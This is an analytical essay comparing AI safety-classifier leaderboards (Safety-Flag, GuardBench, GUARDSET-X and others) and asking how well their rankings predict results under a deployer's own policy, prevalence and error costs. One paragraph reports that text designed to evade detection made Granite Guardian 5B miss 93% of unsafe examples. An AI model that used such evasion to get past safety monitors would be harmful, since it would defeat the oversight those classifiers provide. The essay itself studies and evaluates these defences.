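Hu's Safety-Flag is more reassuring, because removing any one of its seven datasets doesn't change the ranking of the five main models. The datasets are BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiGen, Ethics (a set of moral judgments) and ToxiChat (dialogues from Reddit, not the ToxicChat in other comparisons). Safety-Flag takes 198 to 200 items from each, about half of them unsafe, and gives every model the same items. Hu publishes the item list and every verdict.

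Hu also tried smaller samples. With 50 items per dataset, 92% of 200 random draws reproduced the full ranking, and with 100 items all of them did. These results overstate the ranking's stability a little, because a sample of 100 contains half of the items used for the full ranking.

The results from Safety-Flag and from Ovalle and colleagues are compatible because the scores of Hu's five models are much further apart. These general-purpose models have macro-F1 scores (the average of F1 for unsafe items and F1 for safe ones) of 0.824, 0.793, 0.733, 0.639 and 0.443. The smallest gap, between Google's Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, is about ten times Shieldstral's lead over Iris. Hu doesn't report the same check for the ranking of the four dedicated classifiers.

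The lead can also change a lot while the order stays the same. Hu's error rates for each dataset put Gemma's accuracy about 3.4 points above Qwen's on average. Gemma is about 14 points ahead on Ethics and 6.5 points behind on XSTest. Its lead shrinks to 1.6 points without Ethics and grows to 5.0 without XSTest. The effect of Ethics matters because that dataset tests whether models can judge if actions are moral, which Hu considers outside the task of the dedicated classifiers.

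If the seven datasets were a random sample of possible datasets, the standard error of Gemma's average lead would be about 2.3 points, based on the spread of its margins. Item sampling contributes at most about 1.5 points. Nobody picks datasets at random, so the 2.3 is only a rough guide, but it suggests that Qwen could well come first on seven new datasets. Leave-one-out is an easier test to pass because it keeps six of the seven datasets each time.

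### Diversity against stability

Other fields of AI have the same problem. *The Benchmark Lottery* re-ranked 55 language models on every selection from the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. The 70 ways to choose four tasks produced six winners and nearly 60 different orders for the top three. Many of the models were variants of one design, so small gaps between their scores probably explain part of this. On Long Range Arena, a test with long inputs, removing a single task moved a model from outside the overall top three into first place.

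Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, argue that such instability comes with including varied tasks. They measure diversity by how much the rankings differ between tasks, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for unrelated ones. A benchmark made of one task copied 100 times is perfectly stable, but it has a diversity of 0 and tests only one thing.

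For benchmarks that average scores, they measure stability by replacing some of a task's labels with random ones. This moves all scores on the task towards chance but should keep the models in the same order, so they consider the change irrelevant. They then search for the mixture of random labels across tasks that changes the final ranking most. Across seven real benchmarks and three artificial ones, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs whose order this procedure could reverse. In the most extreme real case, the OpenLLM leaderboard, it could reverse about half of the pairs.

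For benchmarks that combine rankings, they added weaker models instead. In more than half of the eleven benchmarks they tested, adding weaker models could move one of the leading models by at least half the number of places in the leaders' ranking.

The results for averaged scores describe a worst case. The search can keep as few as 1% of a task's true labels, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task a hundredfold. In an average, this has the same effect as cutting the task's weight to a hundredth, which few people would call an irrelevant change. When Zhang and Hardt kept at least 10% of the labels, the largest move by any model still ranged from 18% to 71% of the ranking's length, depending on the benchmark.

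By their formula, the four request sets in Ovalle and colleagues' comparison have a diversity of about 0.20, and Safety-Flag's seven datasets, with its five main models, have a diversity of about 0.32. Safety-Flag's datasets disagree more, yet its ranking holds when any one dataset is left out, and the ranking from Ovalle and colleagues' comparison doesn't. The size of the gaps between models matters at least as much as the diversity of the datasets.

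A leaderboard can look stable because its datasets repeat one another. Removing only the German column from GuardBench raises MD-Judge's average from 74.3 to 75.5, because the French, Italian and Spanish translations still lower it. Removing all four translations raises it to 86.0. A leave-one-out check should therefore remove related datasets together.

A later reply, *Beyond Arrow*, is more optimistic about combining rankings. Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of rankings can occur, but real metrics tend to follow patterns. If classifiers are lined up from the most permissive to the strictest, false-positive rate ranks the permissive end highest, recall ranks the strict end highest, and F1 might rank somewhere in the middle highest. The rankings are called single-peaked if every metric ranks classifiers lower the further they are, on either side, from its top-ranked one. A majority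 vote among the metrics then gives a consistent order, and adding another classifier that fits the pattern doesn't change how the existing ones compare.

*Beyond Arrow* checked for this pattern in results from 57 subject tests, using many sets of language models and metrics. It held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 cases (41%). The paper doesn't test safety classifiers, and its guarantee covers combining metrics on a given dataset, not choosing which datasets to include.

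*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) looks for small selections of datasets that preserve the ranking from a larger collection. This could reduce the amount of testing needed, but the small selection would also reproduce any bias in the larger one.

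## Whether a leaderboard lead predicts results under a deployer's own policy

A lead that is larger than the noise shows which classifier is better on those datasets, under those labels. A deployer needs to know which one will do less damage in a product, counting missed harm and false alarms together. Hu gives a formula for this. Let r be recall, f the false-positive rate, p the prevalence and λ the cost of one miss, measured in false alarms. Then

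cost per message = f(1 − p) + λ(1 − r)p.

Recall and the false-positive rate depend on what people write and on the rules that make a message unsafe, so a leaderboard's figures for them carry over only if its texts and labels resemble the deployer's. Prevalence, p, depends on the traffic, and λ depends on the product. A ranking by F1 fixes both, because p is the share of unsafe items in each dataset and F1 has a built-in balance between misses and false alarms. A lead should therefore predict results well when content, rules, prevalence and λ are all close to the deployer's, and less well the more any of them differs.

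### Seven models, ten public datasets and one private test

Ovalle and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether a leaderboard lead predicts results under a deployer's own policy. They scored seven models, all applying Reflection's policy, on four public sets of requests and six of responses, 13,232 items in all, and averaged the scores in three ways.

The first average used the original labels. The second excluded the 16% of items that the team's filtering had judged to conflict with Reflection's policy. Two of the seven models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, had done that filtering. For the third, the team repeated items of the rarer class in each filtered set until half of the items were harmful. The third average excludes HarmBench's requests because they include no safe items.

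The filter removed 31% of the requests labelled harmful (792 of 2,574) but only 3% of those labelled safe (99 of 3,008). It removed almost the same proportions of responses. If the two models applied the policy correctly, the policy permits almost a third of the content labelled harmful in these datasets.

Reflection's private test, Iris Safety Evaluations, can stand in for a deployer's traffic. It contains 3,195 requests and 4,338 responses, all in English and none involving tools. The team sorted the requests into four levels: clearly harmless, borderline but harmless, borderline but harmful, and clearly harmful. Some responses come from ordinary models and others from models modified to remove their tendency to refuse.

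The table shows the F1 scores on requests, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Original labels | Filtered | Balanced | Iris Safety Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 0.819 (1) | 0.874 (6) | 0.906 (5) | 0.735 (7) |
| Iris Content Guard | 0.816 (2) | 0.941 (2) | 0.949 (1) | 0.888 (1) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.779 (3) | 0.942 (1) | 0.935 (2) | 0.877 (3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.770 (4) | 0.940 (3) | 0.932 (3.5) | 0.885 (2) |
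| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.767 (5) | 0.935 (4) | 0.932 (3.5) | 0.861 (4) |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 0.722 (6) | 0.886 (5) | 0.867 (6) | 0.765 (5) |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 0.690 (7) | 0.862 (7) | 0.836 (7) | 0.747 (6) |

With the original labels, the squared rank differences from the last column add up to 44, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 44) / (7 × 48) = 0.21. After filtering they add up to 8, and the correlation is 0.86. On responses it rises from 0.58 to 0.71. The balanced sets reach 0.83 on requests and 0.96 on responses. (All of these correlations are recalculated from the published F1 scores.)

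At first sight, this strongly supports matching the rules. A deployer with Reflection's policy who trusted the original labels would have picked Shieldstral, which ranks last on the private requests.

### One classifier makes most of the difference

With only seven models, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.79, positive or negative, about 5% of the time, so 0.86 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level but 0.71 is not.

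The result also depends almost entirely on one overrated classifier, Shieldstral, and filtering helped only by lowering its rank. Without Shieldstral, the order of the other six classifiers under the original labels has a correlation of 0.94 with their order on the private requests, and filtering lowers this to 0.83. On responses, filtering lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.54. This is partly because filtering leaves the four best of these six within 0.008 of one another, so their order is close to arbitrary.

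The HarmBench results show how Shieldstral came to be overrated. All 239 HarmBench requests count as harmful, so the published F1 scores are enough to calculate how many each model caught among the 139 requests the filter kept and among the 100 it removed.

| Model | Caught, of 139 kept | Caught, of 100 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 129 | 29 |
| Iris Content Guard | 138 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 138 | 9 |
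| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 137 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 135 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 131 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 127 | 1 |

Shieldstral has the highest total, 158, because it flagged 29 requests that Reflection's policy apparently permits. These flags are correct under the original labels, but Shieldstral had the policy in its prompt, so they look like failures to follow it. Of the requests that are harmful under both the policy and the labels, Shieldstral missed ten and Iris missed one.

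The same table shows a weakness of the filter, which removes an item only if both DeepSeek and GLM disagree with the label. Nearly every removed item had therefore counted as an error for both, so removing these items was bound to raise both models' scores, along with those of any model that tends to agree with them. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered results depend on the two models' decisions.

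Iris's first place on the private test is weak evidence of how well it would do under another deployer's policy, because Reflection made both Iris and the test and wrote the policy. The order of the other six classifiers is more informative, although Shieldstral may have scored lower because it received all 14 categories at once.

A simpler comparison, which doesn't use filtered scores, also supports the view that similar rules matter. The table shows how closely the ranking on each request set, with its original labels, correlates with the ranking on the private requests.

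| Request set | Share that the filter removed | Rank correlation with Iris Safety Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 10% | 0.79 |
| WildGuardTest | 14% | 0.32 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 20% | 0.11 |
| HarmBench | 42% | 0.21 |

Of the four sets, the oldest is also the one whose labels conflict least with Reflection's policy, and it predicts the private ranking best, far better than the average of all four. The pattern is less clear on responses, where XSTest's correlation is only 0.21 even though the filter removed just 2.5% of the set. The seven XSTest scores lie within 0.034 of one another, so they were unlikely to predict the ranking well.

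### The same items under a different standard

The share of harmful requests and the relative seriousness of misses and false alarms can change the ranking even when the texts and rules stay the same. On OpenAI's moderation set after filtering, 26% of the items are harmful, and Iris leads Shieldstral with an F1 score of 0.873 to 0.733. With equal numbers of harmful and safe items, the gap narrows to 0.936 against 0.886. These scores imply that Shieldstral catches about 99% of the harmful requests and flags about 25% of the safe ones, while Iris catches 95% and flags 8%. If only 2% of requests were harmful, which is plausible for a consumer product, the same rates would give F1 scores of about 0.14 for Shieldstral and 0.33 for Iris. A deployer whose priority is to miss as few harmful requests as possible might still prefer Shieldstral.

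Limiting false positives also changes the F1 rankings on Reflection's private test. When each model may flag at most 5% of safe items, DeepSeek falls from second to sixth on requests, and Shieldstral rises from fifth to second on responses. The rankings with and without this limit have a correlation of only 0.43 on requests and 0.58 on responses, although the items, labels and policy are identical.

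The next table shows how well each version of the public average predicts both orders.

| Public average | Requests, F1 | Responses, F1 | Requests, 5% limit | Responses, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.21 | 0.58 | −0.29 | 0.89 |
| Filtered | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Balanced | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

After filtering for the right policy, the public average is a good guide to F1 on requests but a poor guide to detection under a tight limit. For responses under the limit, the original labels are the best guide by a wide margin, though this may well be a coincidence, since Shieldstral happens to do well on both. Even so, these results don't show that matching the policy is enough.

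### When the fourth-placed model is the cheapest

In Hu's Safety-Flag, OLMo-2-7B ranks fourth of five by macro-F1. The table applies the cost formula to Hu's error rates, assuming that 5% of a product's messages are harmful. The last row shows the result for a program that never flags anything.

| Model | Macro-F1 | False-positive rate | Share missed | Cost, λ = 1 | Cost, λ = 10 | Cost, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
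| Gemma-2-9B | 0.824 | 0.272 | 0.075 | 0.262 | 0.296 | 0.333 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.793 | 0.151 | 0.261 | 0.157 | 0.274 | 0.404 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.733 | 0.403 | 0.102 | 0.388 | 0.434 | 0.485 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.639 | 0.098 | 0.541 | 0.120 | 0.364 | 0.634 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.443 | 0.848 | 0.077 | 0.809 | 0.844 | 0.883 |
| Flag nothing | – | 0 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

If a miss and a false alarm count equally, OLMo has the lowest weighted error of the five, at 0.95 × 0.098 + 0.05 × 0.541 = 0.120. It misses more than half of the harmful items, but only 5% of items are harmful, and it raises the fewest false alarms. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, Qwen2.5-7B has the lowest weighted error, and at twenty times Gemma does.

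This example is a good warning against choosing by macro-F1, but a poor argument for OLMo. With equal costs, all five models cost more than having no classifier. OLMo becomes cheaper than flagging nothing only when a miss costs about 4.1 false alarms, and by then Qwen2.5-7B is cheaper still. At this prevalence, no value of λ makes OLMo the right choice:

- Below about 3.9, the deployer does best without any of these models.
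- From about 3.9 to 12.4, Qwen2.5-7B is cheapest.
- Above about 12.4, Gemma is cheapest, until misses cost so much (about 184 false alarms each) that flagging everything is cheaper.

Hu's chart of the lowest-loss model for each situation leaves out the option of flagging nothing, so Hu's advice to prefer OLMo when harm is rare needs to be corrected to account for that option. The error rates also come from public datasets, some of which contain safe items designed to cause false alarms. False-positive rates could be much lower on ordinary traffic, which would make every model compare better with using no model.

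### What tests built around policies find

Other tests replace the usual labels with specific rules, and some produce rankings closer to the public ones than one might expect. OpenAI gave six of its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy.

| OpenAI model | Several policies at once | OpenAI Moderation, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
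|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The average of the two public scores ranks the models in almost the same order as the policy test (rank correlation 0.94), but it badly understates the gaps between them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard beats the general-purpose model it comes from by about 2.5 points on each public set and by 13.8 on the policy test. A deployer who saw only the public scores might reasonably decide that the specialised model's advantage was too small to justify using it.

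The percentages are low partly because the scoring is strict. If a test had five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right only 47% of the time.

Subject area can change the ranking much more. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), another version of the POLY-GUARD paper, compares 19 classifiers by subject area. The table shows F1 scores for the six best on the rules of messaging platforms.

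| Classifier | Messaging | Law | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard (with GPT-4o) | 76.8 | 71.0 | 49.0 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 76.4 | 55.0 |
| MDJudge 2 | 73.7 | 65.6 | 56.5 |
| Aegis Defensive | 73.3 | 52.1 | 63.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 80.2 | 63.8 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 69.5 | 66.8 | 64.0 |

On code generation, the order of these six is exactly reversed, and even the top-ranked classifier may not be good enough to use. About half of the examples break a rule, so a program that flags everything would have an F1 of about 66.7, higher than any of the 19 classifiers on code.

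Rankings can also change when users try to evade the classifier. Kang and colleagues took unsafe examples that five leading classifiers had all caught and added text designed to evade detection. On average, Granite Guardian 5B then missed 93% of the altered examples and WildGuard missed 20%, although Granite Guardian 5B has a slightly higher average F1 on ordinary examples.

Classifiers built for one kind of input can fail almost completely on another. *UniGuard* compares several such classifiers on the agent test ATBench and on two tests where the classifier must apply a supplied rule.

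| Classifier | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B (policy violations) | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| AgentDoG-4B (agent records) | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (prompts and responses) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard 0.6B (several formats) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

PolicyGuard has the highest score on PolicyGuardBench but the lowest on ATBench. Qwen3Guard, which has an F1 of 85.2 on WildGuardTest's prompts, scores 4.3 on PolicyGuardBench. Qwen3Guard was trained to recognise harmful content, but an agent can break a company's rule without producing any.

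The last two rows show even more clearly that leaderboards can miss large differences between models. UniGuard is the same small Qwen3Guard model after further training on conversations and agent records. On eight standard tests of prompts and responses, the two differ by an average of 0.35 points, so a leaderboard of those tests would show them as nearly equal. On the three tests in the table, UniGuard leads by an average of 45 points. Its developers chose the comparison, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to their choice.

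### Long policies are harder than single questions

How well a classifier follows a supplied policy also depends on the policy. Mistral's test asks one question at a time, and a typical item in *Shieldstral* asks whether a text describes physical violence. The texts for which the answer is no include some about a related harm, such as kidnapping. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B and Shieldstral both have an F1 above 90 on this test, as does NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. With Reflection's 14 categories, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B scores only 76.5 on requests and Shieldstral 73.5.

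*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models on policies closer to those that a company might write. Language models produced 1,000 long conversations and three policies for each. The simplest policies have about 16 separate rules. The next level adds exceptions that excuse a violation and conditions that make otherwise acceptable behaviour a violation. The hardest policies state such rules in invented terms, so that a model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training. A model has to name exactly the rules that a conversation breaks, about six on average.

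| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, one rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

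GPT-5.5 had the best overall score of the 15 models tested. The two OpenAI classifiers almost never apply a policy with exceptions exactly right when given the whole policy at once. The larger one succeeds about twenty times as often when asked about one rule at a time, with the related exceptions already gathered. This costs more because a policy with 29 rules needs 29 queries per conversation.

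Some deployers only need to know whether to block a message, which is easier than naming every rule it breaks, so these percentages shouldn't be read as ordinary accuracy. But no public F1 score would have predicted the fall from 38.6% to 2.0%, which is still a reason to test a classifier with the deployer's real policy, including its exceptions.

### The case for leaderboards as a first filter

Leaderboards are still useful. A team can't label its own data for every available classifier, but it can use the published results to rule out weak ones fairly reliably.

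Across the 19 classifiers that Kang and colleagues tested, the rankings for messaging and code generation have a correlation of 0.80, despite the reversal at the top. The winner in each of the benchmark's 12 subject areas is among the six best on messaging. A team that shortlisted those six using only the messaging results would have included the best classifier for law, finance or code.

Choosing by the average would also have sacrificed surprisingly little performance. Granite Guardian 3B, which has the highest average over the 12 areas, trails the best classifier in each area by 2.8 points on average and by 7.3 at most, on streaming platforms. Picking a weak classifier instead could lower the score by 60 points or more.

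Safety-Flag gives further evidence that the ranking is useful to deployers who let the classifier decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. Hu measured how well each model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and the five models rank in the same order as they do by macro-F1. If people review the half of cases a model is least confident about, the error rate on the other half is 8.4% for Gemma and 24.7% for OLMo.

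But the filter has to be loose. Keeping only the top three on Ovalle and colleagues' public requests would have dropped DeepSeek, which is second on the private test, and kept Shieldstral, which is last. The filter also works only for the kind of input the leaderboard covers. A team that monitors agents could easily discard AgentDoG or UniGuard because of their middling scores on chatbot prompts.

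A leaderboard of existing classifiers also leaves out any classifier a deployer could train itself. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is given the policy directly. A company with that much labelled data may therefore get better results by training its own classifier than by choosing one from a leaderboard.

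### From a leaderboard to a choice

A team should start with the scores for each dataset, not the total. It can then drop the datasets that don't resemble its traffic, those that a candidate classifier's developer trained on, and those on which all the candidates score the same. Artificial Analysis advises teams in high-stakes fields to weight recall on the kinds of harm relevant to them more heavily than aggregate F1.

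Someone on the team can check the rules by labelling perhaps 50 items from each remaining dataset under the company's policy, without seeing the original labels. If a third of the harmful labels are wrong under that policy, as happened with Reflection's, the dataset needs relabelling or should be dropped.

The next step is to reweight what remains, using recall and the false-positive rate instead of F1. The team should weight recall by the mix of harmful messages it expects, and the false-positive rate by the mix of safe ones. It then puts its own prevalence of harmful messages and the weight it gives each type of error into the formula.

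Suppose a team wants to screen prompts to a chatbot and is considering the five models from Safety-Flag. The team would exclude Ethics, ToxiGen, ToxiChat and BeaverTails because they don't consist of chatbot prompts, leaving XSTest, WildGuard and Aegis. With equal weights and a prevalence of 5%, the three leading candidates compare as follows.

| Model | False-positive rate | Share missed | Cost, λ = 1 | Cost, λ = 10 |
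|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.297 | 0.060 | 0.285 | 0.312 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.160 | 0.190 | 0.162 | 0.247 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.187 | 0.227 | 0.189 | 0.291 |

Qwen2.5-7B now has the lowest weighted error of the five under both weightings. OLMo loses the lead it had when false positives and misses were weighted equally, because it flags 41% of the safe items in Aegis and most of its low false-positive rate came from datasets this team doesn't need. The calculation takes a few minutes and uses only published numbers, but it relies on public labels and about 600 items. It is meant to produce a shortlist of perhaps three to five candidates.

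The shortlisted classifiers then need a test on the team's own messages. A purely random sample is inefficient when harm is rare, since 1,000 messages at a prevalence of 5% contain only about 50 harmful ones, too few to distinguish similar classifiers. Labelling only the messages that the classifiers flag takes less work but leaves out the harmful messages that all of them miss. Combining a random sample with flagged messages works better than using either alone.

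Suppose a team runs its shortlisted classifiers on 10,000 logged messages, and together they flag 800. People label all 800, plus 1,000 chosen at random from the other 9,200. They find 300 harmful messages among the flagged ones and 5 in the random sample. Each of those 5 represents 9.2 messages, so the logs contain about 300 + 46 = 346 harmful messages. A classifier that caught 270 of them has a recall of about 270 / 346 = 0.78. Using only the flagged messages would have given 0.90. The team has labelled 1,800 messages instead of 10,000. The 46 is a rough estimate based on only five messages, but an error in it would change every classifier's recall by the same proportion and leave their order unchanged.

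At least two people should label some of the same messages. If they often disagree, the policy is probably unclear, and no classifier can follow it reliably.

Ovalle and colleagues recommend that teams also choose the cut-off on a labelled sample of their own conversations, because false-positive rates in production may differ from those on Reflection's test. It is safest to set cut-offs and adjust policy prompts on half the sample and compare the classifiers on the other. Otherwise the comparison favours whichever classifier the team spent longest adjusting.

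Some companies that run classifiers in production already test them on their own traffic. Ming and colleagues judge Sangfor's classifier mainly on test sets built from real traffic, and use six public benchmarks to check that its general ability hasn't declined. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system for AI agents in which every new policy has to pass three sets of examples: one of clear-cut cases, one of attacks and borderline cases, and one sampled from live traffic. The new policy then runs in shadow mode, where it is applied to real messages without affecting what users see. If it passes, it begins to block messages in a limited share of traffic; otherwise, the old policy stays in place.
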